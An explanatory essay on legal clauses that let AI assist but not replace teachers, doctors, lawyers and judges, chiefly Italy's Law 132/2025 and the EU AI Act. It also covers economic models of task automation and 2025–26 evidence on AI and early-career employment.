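# Rules that let AI assist but not replace teachers, doctors and lawyers, and whether they hold as AI improves

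## What the clauses reserve to people

An assist-but-not-replace clause is a legal or professional rule that lets artificial intelligence support a professional's work but reserves the role, the decision or most of the work for a person. Legislatures, ministries and professional bodies have written such clauses for teachers, doctors, therapists, lawyers and judges, most of them in the past few years. Some clauses require only that a qualified human hold the post, others require a human to make the final decision, and a few require a human to do most of the work.

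Suppose a lawyer in Milan has a client who wants to appeal a judgment in December 2026. The lawyer uploads the file to an AI system, which picks the grounds of appeal, finds the precedents and drafts a twenty-page brief in ten minutes. The lawyer spends three hours checking the draft, corrects two citations, then signs and files it. Italian law requires the lawyer to hold a licence and sign the brief. Article 13 of Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general statute on AI, also requires them to tell the client about the AI systems they use, confine AI to support, and make sure that intellectual work prevails in the service they sell. It is hard to say whether this lawyer has met that last condition.

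In labour economics, a task is a single activity within a job, such as reading a scan, drafting a contract or marking an essay, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A licence to practise normally covers the whole job, while AI takes over tasks one at a time. A reserved task is one that the law requires a person to perform, even if a machine could do it. In a sign-off, a licensed person approves an output and takes responsibility for it.

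People use "review" for very different amounts of attention. Meaningful review means that a person examines a particular output and has the time, information, skill and authority to change or reject it. Nominal oversight satisfies the wording of a rule, but nobody would expect it to change the outcome. The Milan lawyer's signature is sign-off. The two corrected citations show that some review took place, but not that the lawyer would have caught a badly chosen ground of appeal.

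### Five types of clause

The clauses differ most in what they reserve to people. Some reserve the role of person of record, meaning the person who is legally the teacher, prescriber, lawyer or judge in a given case. Illinois and California, for example, require a qualified human as the instructor of a community college course. A college would break such a rule by listing a chatbot as the instructor, or by listing nobody. If the rule requires nothing more, AI could prepare the lectures, answer students' questions and grade the essays while the named instructor does very little.

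A final-decision clause reserves the last step to a person. Italy's rule for medicine works this way, so a hospital would breach it if software prescribed a drug before a doctor had decided on it. The rule would still allow AI to take the patient's history, read the scan, propose a diagnosis and rank the treatments, and the doctor could accept the top suggestion every time. Clauses of this type rarely specify how long the person deciding must spend on a case or what they must examine.

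Prevalence clauses require the human contribution to be larger than the AI's. The main example is Article 13 of the Italian law. On paper this is the most demanding type, because a professional who checks and approves everything can still breach it by doing too little of the work. AI can do any amount of supporting work as long as the human share remains larger. Applying these clauses requires a way to compare the two shares.

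Other clauses list tasks that AI may not perform. Illinois's 2025 law on therapy, for example, bars AI from therapeutic conversation with clients, among other things. Breaches are comparatively easy to spot, because it is enough to check whether AI performed a listed task. But these clauses don't restrict tasks left off the list, including those that did not exist when legislators wrote it.

The last type bans AI from giving professional advice or using a professional title, and it mostly binds the company that runs the system. New York's S7263, which targets chatbots that give advice reserved to licensed professions, is an example. A chatbot that introduced itself to the public as an attorney would clearly breach such a ban, but the same model could write legal advice for a licensed lawyer to pass on to a client without breaching it. The ban protects the licensed person's role as intermediary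 between the AI and the public.

### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy's law is a good test case because it uses several of these formulas side by side. It took effect on 10 October 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) and was the first national AI statute in the EU to sit alongside the EU's AI Act. *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA*, an October 2025 memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, warned that it was unclear how the law's provisions would apply and doubtful whether they fit with EU law.

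Under Article 7, the healthcare rule, AI systems support prevention, diagnosis, care and the choice of therapy, but the decision always rests with those who practise medicine ("è sempre rimessa agli esercenti la professione medica") (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Patients have a right to know that AI is in use. *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), a circular from FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' orders, put the article under the heading "Atto medico" (medical act). The word "medica" seems to matter, because Article 10, which sets up a national AI platform for care, distinguishes doctors from health professionals in general. A nurse who acted on an AI diagnosis with no doctor involved would therefore arguably breach Article 7.

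Article 10 also shows how little a final-decision clause may require. The platform is to offer doctors "suggerimenti non vincolanti" (non-binding suggestions). This wording defines only the legal force of a suggestion, so a doctor who follows every one without checking it is still, in law, the person who decided.

The law goes further for the courts. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on the evaluation of facts and evidence, and on the adoption of measures. It covers the steps leading to a judgment as well as the judgment itself, so it is part final-decision clause and part task list. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling ancillary administration. The line between those uses and the reserved decisions is hard to draw. A system that condenses 4,000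 pages of evidence into ten determines which evidence the judge is likely to weigh, even though it makes no decision itself.

Law 132 has no separate clause for teachers, and no provision names teaching as a human task. Its article on public administration makes the human official solely responsible for any measure in which AI played a part.

#### Why "prevalence" has no measure

Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", the Italian term for lawyers, accountants, engineers, architects and others who sell expert work. They may use AI only for instrumental and support activities, and the intellectual work that is the object of the service must prevail ("con prevalenza del lavoro intellettuale oggetto della prestazione d'opera"). The article contains no unit, threshold, test or penalty. It also doesn't use the word "human", although the context makes it clear enough that human work is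 meant.

Unless a clause specifies how to measure the work, the same case gets opposite results depending on the measure. Suppose the Milan brief would have taken thirty hours by hand. Measured by time spent, the lawyer did about 95% of the work, with three hours against the machine's ten minutes. Measured by labour saved, the machine did 90%, because it saved twenty-seven of the thirty hours. The machine also wrote nearly all the words, and it contributed more to the choice of argument, since it picked the grounds of appeal and the lawyer accepted them. Measuring by time spent makes the clause easier to satisfy as machines get faster, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

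It is also unclear whether to count the work on each task or on the whole case. A lawyer who lets AI draft every brief but alone handles the interviews, the negotiation and the hearing may well do most of the work on the case, but would be in breach on every brief if each were judged separately. The phrase "the object of the service" arguably refers to the whole engagement, which is the more lenient reading.

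Article 2232 of the Italian Civil Code lets professionals use substitutes and assistants under their own direction and responsibility, within limits. A partner could therefore sign a brief that a trainee had largely written. Read literally, Article 13 is stricter about AI than the Code is about trainees. Fabiano (2025), in *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*, describes the new rule as part of more than half a century of updates to professional working methods, but finds that the peculiar nature of a professional's service creates "delicati problemi applicativi" (delicate problems of application).

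Enforcement is weak. The article sets no penalty, which presumably leaves the professional order's disciplinary power and a claim by an unhappy client. Either would need evidence of who did what, and the lawyer holds nearly all of it. The duty to inform the client is much easier to check, since a notice either exists or does not. It is also the part that the professions took up quickly. In Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, the national council of accountants offers its members a model contract clause for informing clients. A client who signs it learns that the accountant uses AI, but not necessarily how the work is divided between the two.

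#### The implementing decree of 2026

The government had a chance to supply the missing measure in 2026, because Law 132 had delegated to it the power to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The cabinet approved a first draft on 10 June and gave it final approval on 4 August, as reported in Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). The government published it in October as Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, which has been in force since 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*.

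The decree also changes the rules on professional training and fees. Professional orders have six months to add compulsory AI courses to their continuing education rules (professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs*, 2026). Quotidiano Sanità's *AI. Dal 23 ottobre in vigore il nuovo decreto* (2026) describes matching changes to continuing medical education. Ministries have twelve months to update the parameters for "fair pay", the statutory standard for professional fees, to reflect the risk class of the AI system used. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* covers the effect on lawyers.

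The reasoning in the explanatory report to the draft, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), is that riskier systems demand more skill, heavier checking and more responsibility from the professional, which may justify a higher fee. This treats review as work that somebody has to pay for. But the fee depends on the system's risk class, so a lawyer who checks for three minutes would get the same adjustment as one who checks for three hours. As the report explains them, neither the training article nor the pay article sets a test for "prevalence".

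Article 40 of the same draft is far more exact, but it protects workers, not clients or patients. An employer may not hire, dismiss or discipline anyone, or change their contract, solely on the basis of automated processing. A natural person with the necessary powers must make the final decision, and can re-examine the premises of the algorithm's assessment and depart from the result, giving reasons. A dismissal that breaks the ban on fully automated decisions is void. The drafters were able to specify what the human must be able to do and attach a consequence, so leaving both out of Article 13 was a choice. Even Article 40, though, secures only the power to depart from the result and does not ensure that anyone uses it.

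### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most general version of the duty. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that takes in software for grading students or deciding admissions, software that helps judges to research and interpret facts and law, and many diagnostic tools that count as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

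- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

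Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, but it does not generally oblige them to look at each output before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article explicitly requires that overseers have time to examine each case. A hospital could give a well-trained radiologist full power to override the system, assign that radiologist 400 scans a day, and still have a reasonable argument that it had complied.

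The duty does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package of simplifications. It became Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline (Tufarelli and La Porta, 2026). Fabi (2026), in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*, gives 2027 as the new start for high-risk systems, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2028.

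In Italy, Law 132 requires ministerial authorisation for experiments with AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully implemented, so the delay will presumably make this interim regime last longer than its drafters expected. The delay does not affect the lawyer in Milan, because the Act's high-risk list covers AI that assists judicial authorities, not a private lawyer's drafting tool. Article 13 of the Italian law, which does not say how to measure "prevalence", governs the brief both now and after 2027. Even for judges, the Act's stronger language about a human making the final decision is in recital 61, outside the operative articles.

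### Survival in law and survival of content

Suppose that by 2028 the drafts are so good that three hours of checking turn up nothing, month after month. The lawyer cuts the check to one hour, then to ten minutes, then to a glance at the first page. Article 13 is still in force, unchanged. The client still gets the notice, the lawyer's name is still at the foot of the brief, and no disciplinary body has any reason to look. But the lawyer no longer does the work the clause was meant to reserve, and if the same thing happens across the firm, much of the junior lawyers' work disappears too. Economists and lawyers sometimes use the term "hollowing out" for a job or occupation that keeps its title but loses its substantive tasks, or its middle and junior ranks.

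A clause can stay in force after the human work it reserves has disappeared, so its legal status and its practical effect need separate judgments. Judging legal status is fairly easy. It means reading the statute, looking for repeals, exemptions and postponements, and checking whether anyone has ever enforced it. Judging practical effect means finding out what the person does and sees, how much time they have, whether they could do the task without the machine, and what happens to them when they disagree with it. Practice can also be stricter than the law, since insurers and clients may insist on careful human review where no law requires it.

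ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), a summary by Italy's national builders' association, reports the government's principle for its 2026 measures as being that AI may support decisions but may not replace human responsibility. Law 132 reserves decisions to doctors and judges, and a share of the work to lawyers. The 2026 principle reserves less, because a person can carry responsibility without having done or decided much.

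A low rate of disagreement is not enough to show that a clause no longer reserves any real judgment to people. A reviewer who has not changed an AI draft in six months may have stopped reading, or may be reading closely and finding nothing wrong. The two look the same from the outside, and as AI systems improve, the second explanation becomes more plausible and harder to test.

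## How a reserved task shapes the job around it

Article 7 of Italy's law reserves only the decision to doctors, and the tasks it leaves open to AI take up far more of the working day. For more than twenty years, labour economists have studied what happens to such tasks, and the people who did them, when machines are introduced. Several of their models apply fairly directly to assist-but-not-replace clauses, though they don't all lead to the same conclusion.

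### Displacement, new tasks and demand

In the task-based model, producing anything, whether a court brief or a diagnosis, means completing a set of tasks, and each task goes to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) reviews this model and uses it to explain the main labour market trends of recent decades.

*The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 guide to models of automation by the Toronto economist Joshua Gans, summarises the model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2019. Automation displaces people because capital takes over tasks that workers used to do. Innovation can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Cheaper production may also lead customers to buy more, which raises demand for the remaining work. In a law firm, for example, AI takes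 over the drafting, somebody now has to check citations and write notices to clients about AI, and cheaper appeals may bring in people who would not have appealed before. Overall, employment can rise or fall.

A clause affects the first of these steps by barring the machine from one task. It may add a little to the second, because reviewing AI drafts is a new task. It does not raise demand, which often decides how many people keep their jobs. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm dismisses nine people. If the lower price makes customers buy far more calculators, it hires. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Higher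 productivity tends to add jobs when the elasticity is above one and to remove them when it is below one.

### Which tasks the machine takes

The basic model counts tasks but leaves out how hard they are. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that workers must do every task a machine doesn't do, and that experts can do all the tasks but novices can do only the easy ones. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder, so fewer people qualify for it, pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining job, so employment rises and pay falls.

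Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. American bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly routine work and kept the problem-solving. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 to about $18 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their work and kept the counting and shelving. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The same pattern holds across the 303 occupations in the study. Autor and Thompson added taxi drivers as an example in 2026 lecture slides. The number of drivers rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018 and their relative wages fell by 5%, presumably because satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets less valuable.

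Legislators tend to reserve the task they consider hardest, such as the judge's evaluation of evidence or the doctor's choice of treatment. If AI takes over only the routine work around that task, Autor and Thompson's model predicts that the profession will become smaller and better paid.

AI can take over the harder tasks first, though. In the Milan case it picked the grounds of appeal, and the lawyer corrected two citations. If work were normally divided this way, a competent paralegal could do most of the lawyer's part, and the model would predict an influx of paralegals and lower pay. The rule that only a licensed lawyer may sign prevents that influx, so pay could stay high for some time after the job had stopped using the expertise that the licence certifies.

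### What ties tasks together

Autor and Thompson assume that an occupation's tasks stay together. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when they might be separated. In its two-task model, AI can either assist with one task while a human still does the whole job, or do that task autonomously and leave the other to the human. The outcome depends on how costly it is to split the bundle. In a weak bundle, where splitting costs little, AI takes over the task and the job narrows. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work, but the human still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of what the customer pays.

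A job can become narrower without employment falling right away. In the model, AI starts to reduce employment in weak-bundle occupations only when demand for the product is inelastic enough. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* explains that these jobs hold up while customers want more of the cheaper product, and decline once customers have as much as they want.

Luis Garicano's newsletter essay *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, gives three reasons why a job can be a strong bundle, meaning that its tasks are hard to separate. First, demand can be unpredictable. A routine customer call may turn delicate halfway through, and passing it back and forth between AI and a person is expensive. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years told Garicano's co-author that the coordination cost "would be too high".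 Second, doing one task can make a person better at the next, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. Third, it can be hard to tell who contributed what to a joint product, which matters when something goes wrong and a bank or regulator wants to hold somebody responsible. Booking flights had none of these features. Employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak, and the remaining agents have moved into planning expensive trips.

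### A clause as a legal tie

An assist-but-not-replace clause adds a legal cost to splitting up the tasks in a job. Suppose a clinic could save €40 a case by letting AI deliver a diagnosis without a doctor, but would lose €10 a case to extra errors and complaints. Without a clause, the clinic would gain €30 a case by removing the doctor. If a clause exposes it to fines, void documents or the loss of its licence, and their expected cost is more than €30 a case, it keeps the doctor. The clause's effect therefore depends on enforcement. Article 13 of the Italian law sets no penalty, so the legal cost it adds for a law firm may be close to zero.

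A legal requirement also ties fewer tasks together than a practical benefit does. A radiologist's employer has a reason to have the same person talk to the patient and read the scan, because talking to the patient improves the reading. A rule that a doctor must make the decision doesn't require the doctor to do any of the work leading up to it. A prevalence clause, which requires human work to predominate, would keep more of the job together if anyone could measure how much of the work was human.

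*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk at Princeton, says that if coordination costs fall, AI could do more and more of the tasks until "only shells of jobs remain". In Garicano's account, more people can then do these jobs, and the premium that workers earned disappears. A clause that reserves a task for humans, combined with a licence, keeps those extra people out, so the jobs can go on paying well.

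*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper in a Stanford series on transformative AI, models a more hopeful possibility, in which performing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. People keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with the tasks it can't do. A lawyer might draft one brief in five by hand to stay a good judge of the four that AI drafts. In the model, automating the first few tasks in a cluster changes output very little, and finishing the cluster changes it much more. But the lawyer has this reason to draft only if somebody wants good judgement at the end, and a rule that a quick signature satisfies doesn't create that demand.

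### Where the freed time goes

If AI does most of a job, the professional could spend the time saved on the reserved task. This is the central mechanism in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one bad step ruins the whole product, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

As Imas sets it out, a job has n tasks, and output Y is the product of their qualities:

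Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

A worker has h hours in total and spends hₛ of them on task s, which gives that task a quality of a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. With the hours spread evenly, each task has quality ah/n and output is (ah/n)^n. The firm can rent a machine for any task at a cost of r, and the machine delivers a fixed quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker divides all h hours among the n − k that are left, and output becomes:

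Y = θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

Comparing the two expressions shows that output rises whenever

θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The last factor is below one, so output can rise even if the machine is somewhat worse than the worker was. In a job of five equal tasks, where a clause reserves one for the worker and AI does the other four, the threshold is about 0.67. Output therefore rises if the machine is more than about two-thirds as good as the worker was at those four tasks. If it matches the worker's old quality, output is five times higher, because the worker can now give the reserved task five times as much attention.

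This model is the most favourable to the clauses. The reserved task becomes the bottleneck, the professional concentrates on it, and labour income can rise even as most of the tasks disappear. But the model relies on two strong assumptions: that the worker still spends all h hours, and that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. A doctor who spends an hour instead of twelve minutes on a difficult diagnosis may well do better, but a fifth hour on a routine prescription renewal would probably add little.

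The model also follows a single worker. Imas points out that if a job has twenty tasks and AI takes one, the firm still needs a person for the other nineteen. He argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate when few human tasks remain, since only then can they remove the position. A clause guarantees that one human task always remains, but an employer with sixty people doing the same twenty tasks can save most of the wage bill without abolishing the position. If AI takes nineteen tasks of equal length, three people can do the twentieth for everybody.

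### Chains of automated steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason why a firm might not want the professional to stay involved beyond the reserved task. They model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, use AI for it and check the result, or leave it to AI as part of a chain, in which each output feeds into the next step and a person checks only the last one. Because the whole chain needs only one check, adding a step requires no extra checking and only makes success somewhat less likely. Giving that step to a person instead ends the chain and creates another checkpoint.

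Suppose a case takes five steps, AI gets each one right 99% of the time independently of the others, and a person takes six minutes to check a chain of steps. AI completes all five steps correctly about 95% of the time, so checking takes about 6.3 minutes per finished case, including repeats after failures. If a law reserves the third step for a person, who takes twelve minutes to do it, AI is left with two chains of two steps. Each chain needs about 6.1 minutes of checking, so the human time per case rises to roughly 24 minutes. The law adds about eighteen minutes, of which about six come from the second check.

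If the law instead reserves the last step and defines it as approval, the clause costs the firm almost nothing, because the firm was going to check the final result anyway. Most final-decision clauses have this form. The Italian rule for judges is stricter because it covers the evaluation of facts and evidence, which comes in the middle of the work.

Firms already seem to behave as the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues combined data on AI use with descriptions of business processes and occupations, and found that the steps AI performs are next to each other far more often than chance would produce. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to perform those whose neighbouring steps it also performed. The researchers used a language model to order the tasks within occupations, but the pattern also appears in processes that practitioners put in order. Firms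 can therefore give AI a task that people do better because of its place in the workflow, unless a law reserves that task for people.

How the work is arranged matters particularly for teachers. The February 2026 version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues compares lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares research, slides and examples in one block, so AI can do these steps in a row with one check at the end. A tutor's preparation alternates with questions and answers, which leaves few consecutive steps for AI until it can do all of the tutoring. A rule that a human must be the teacher would then affect the two jobs quite differently.

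In this model, better AI changes little until it is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile, and then the firm reorganises at once. A clause reserving a task could look harmless to an employer for years and then become a serious constraint within months.

### Protection for the top job only

Most briefs and diagnoses come from a senior and several juniors, rather than the single professional discussed so far. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how work divides between them. A job's wage reflects its most expert task, so having a senior do routine work uses expensive time. Handing that work to a junior creates extra work, because the junior must reconstruct what the senior already knew. In the model, job boundaries balance the expense of senior time against this extra work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) applies a similar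 idea to freelancers and adds that AI can shift the boundaries by making it easier to pass context between tasks or workers.

When AI takes over the junior's task, the effect on jobs depends on who can run the machine. The job splits if standardised interfaces let anybody use the machine's output, but if running it requires a particular worker's context, that worker's job can grow to include it. Gans finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

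Assist-but-not-replace clauses fit this description because they nearly always name the most senior person. Article 13 protects the share of work done by the professional who sells the service, and Article 7 protects the doctor's decision. Neither mentions the trainee who used to find the precedents or the resident who used to write the first report. A partner who asks AI for the research keeps a protected position and no longer needs the trainee. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find that the number of young workers fell in the American occupations most exposed to AI, mostly in office and customer service jobs, while overall employment was stable.

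### A staffing example

Suppose a service handles 100,000 cases a year, such as insurance appeals, scans or permit applications. Each case takes a licensed professional 60 minutes, so the service needs 100,000 hours of work a year. A full-time professional works 1,600 hours a year, so the service needs the equivalent of 62.5 full-time professionals.

Under a law that lets AI assist but requires a licensed person to approve every case, AI might become able to do everything except a six-minute review. A service with 100,000 cases would then need 10,000 hours of licensed work, or 6.25 people at 1,600 hours each. If the review shrank to one minute, it would need 1,667 hours, or about one person.

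| Human time per case | Cases one person can handle in a year | People needed for 100,000 cases | Cases needed to employ 62.5 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1,600 | 62.5 | 100,000 |
| 6 minutes | 16,000 | 6.25 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 minute | 96,000 | 1.04 | 6,000,000 |

The service complies with the law in every row. A real employer would keep a few more people to cover holidays, illness and night shifts, and some of the original staff might move to jobs such as testing the system, but these numbers are small compared with the 56 posts lost between the first row and the second.

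Juniors lose more jobs than seniors when the reserved task is a senior's review. If the original 60 minutes per case were 50 minutes of preparation by a junior and ten minutes of judgement by a senior, the service began with about 52 juniors and ten seniors. With AI preparing the cases and a senior reviewing each one for six minutes, it needs about six seniors and no juniors.

A clause of this kind therefore reserves a task for people but sets no minimum for how many people do it, what they are paid or how long they spend on each case.

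More demand could make up for the lost hours. To keep all 62.5 people busy, the service would need a million cases a year with six-minute reviews, or six million with one-minute reviews. How far the price could fall depends on how much of it is labour. If professional time were the only cost and the provider passed on the whole saving, six-minute reviews would cut the price by 90%, and a demand elasticity of one would keep employment where it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, volume would rise to about 316,000 cases and the service would employ about twenty people.

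Professional time is rarely the only cost. If it accounts for half the price, with the rest covering premises, insurance and equipment, cutting review to six minutes lowers the price by only 45%. A tenfold increase in volume would then require a price elasticity of demand of nearly four. At one minute, the sixtyfold increase would require an elasticity of about six. AI's running costs would raise both elasticities. A provider that keeps the old price gains no extra demand from the shorter review.

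Demand might grow most for legal help if prices fell, because many people with a legal problem currently go without a lawyer. Cheaper marking would not much change the number of children who need a teacher.

### Where the models disagree

The simplest final-decision clause requires a human to approve each output. *O-Ring Automation* and *Chaining Tasks* make opposite predictions about how much time is then spent on each case. In *O-Ring Automation*, the hours that AI frees go into the approval, which becomes longer and better. In *Chaining Tasks*, approval is a fixed cost that the firm wants to spread over as many automated steps as possible, so the same check covers more of the work. Which prediction fits a service depends largely on whether the client notices and pays for extra attention. A company fighting a large lawsuit probably wants the partner to spend the time AI saves on strategy.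 An insurer that pays a fixed fee per scan has little reason to pay more for a longer reading, and the doctor earns the same either way.

The models also make different predictions about pay. Suppose that AI becomes better than most doctors at diagnosis and the law still leaves the decision to a doctor. In Autor and Thompson's model, AI has taken over an expert task, so less qualified people should be able to enter the job and pay should fall. In Garicano, Li and Wu's model, the legal clause has made the bundle strong, so the doctor keeps the patient and most of the revenue. The difference depends on who is allowed to do the job. Silicon Continent suggests that a nurse practitioner with AI support could handle cases that used to need a doctor, as Autor and Thompson's model predicts. Italy's wording, which leaves the decision to those who practise medicine, arguably forbids this. A clause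 that let nurses make the final decision would sound almost the same but create a very different labour market for doctors.

Predictions about employment depend heavily on what each model assumes about demand. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one for every occupation, so customers never have enough of what it produces. They acknowledge that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks. The staffing example assumes instead that volume stays fixed. The choice may not matter much for modest productivity gains. But when review time falls from an hour to a minute, the service hires more people under the first assumption and keeps one person under the second, with the same clause in force.

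## What AI has done so far to professional jobs and training

From the 1980s, software and automated machinery took over routine clerical and factory tasks in rich countries. Many of the people who did those tasks earned middling wages, and their share of employment shrank. Jobs grew at the top of the wage scale, in management and the professions, and at the bottom, in care, cleaning and food service. Economists called this "hollowing out" long before generative AI. Lawyers and doctors mostly gained, because word processors and databases made them faster and no computer could interpret a contract or a scan.

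Generative AI can interpret contracts and scans, so firms could keep their senior professionals but stop hiring the juniors who do the drafting and first reading. Gans's model of senior and junior work predicts roughly this when a rule protects only the senior job. Data from 2025 and 2026 allow a first check of this prediction, although most come from outside the licensed professions.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

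In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for many American employers. They followed the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks.

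Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

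Employment of young people fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and base pay barely changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where, according to a classification of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, people mostly have AI do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help them with tasks, employment held steady or rose, especially for workers over 40.

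Assist-but-not-replace clauses are meant to keep AI on the helping side of that line, so this is mildly encouraging. But the classification describes only what one user does in a conversation. A law partner who works through a research question with AI is using it as an assistant, and may also be using it instead of a trainee.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not know which firms in their sample use AI. They compare occupations, so any other shock to office work after 2022 could produce the same gap. They present their results as descriptive, not as proof that AI caused the gap.

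### Interest rates, remote work and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) found in job-posting data that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. American interest rates began to rise that March, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet add that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds is unusually sensitive to any hiring freeze, because that group depends almost entirely on new hires, while older groups also gain workers as younger ones age into them.

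In a February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argued that interest rates are a poor explanation for the extra decline in employment among young workers. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. In their August update, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without controls, and by 17.8 points after controlling for interest-rate sensitivity. The control is imperfect because it is based on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods industries. Still, the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

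Remote work is a competing explanation that is harder to rule out. A study of 650 million hiring records in four advanced economies, summarised in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI…* (2026), found that the falling share of junior hires is more closely linked to home and hybrid working than to AI. Employers may be reluctant to hire beginners who would have no one working beside them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, their estimate shrinks only to about 15 points. They suspect the results differ because they used payroll records, while the other study used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

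Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the payroll result most. It halves the estimate to about 9 points, and in a second sample of firms cuts it to about 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This drop is hard to interpret. Graduates who lost schooling in the pandemic may be weaker recruits, which could explain part of the result without AI. But AI is best at the written, codified knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

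The payroll sample also shows a larger gap than national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records, which over-represent large firms. It was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for that estimate includes zero. However, *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper based on administrative records, associates AI exposure with fewer early-career hires in most sectors, and dates some of the shift to the pandemic.

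According to the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, young people's prospects depend on the business cycle more than on anything else, but AI has played a meaningful part in their recent decline. An analysis from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, finds no notable fall in entry-level employment until 2024 once controls are added. That timing seems about right, since other factors probably explain most of the decline around 2022. An effect of AI is much more plausible by 2024, when more firms had adopted better models.

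### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Unlike the payroll study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has data on which workers use chatbots. Late in 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations that include teachers and legal professionals. They matched the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how these changed for people who had taken up chatbots and for similar people who had not. The differences averaged close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release.

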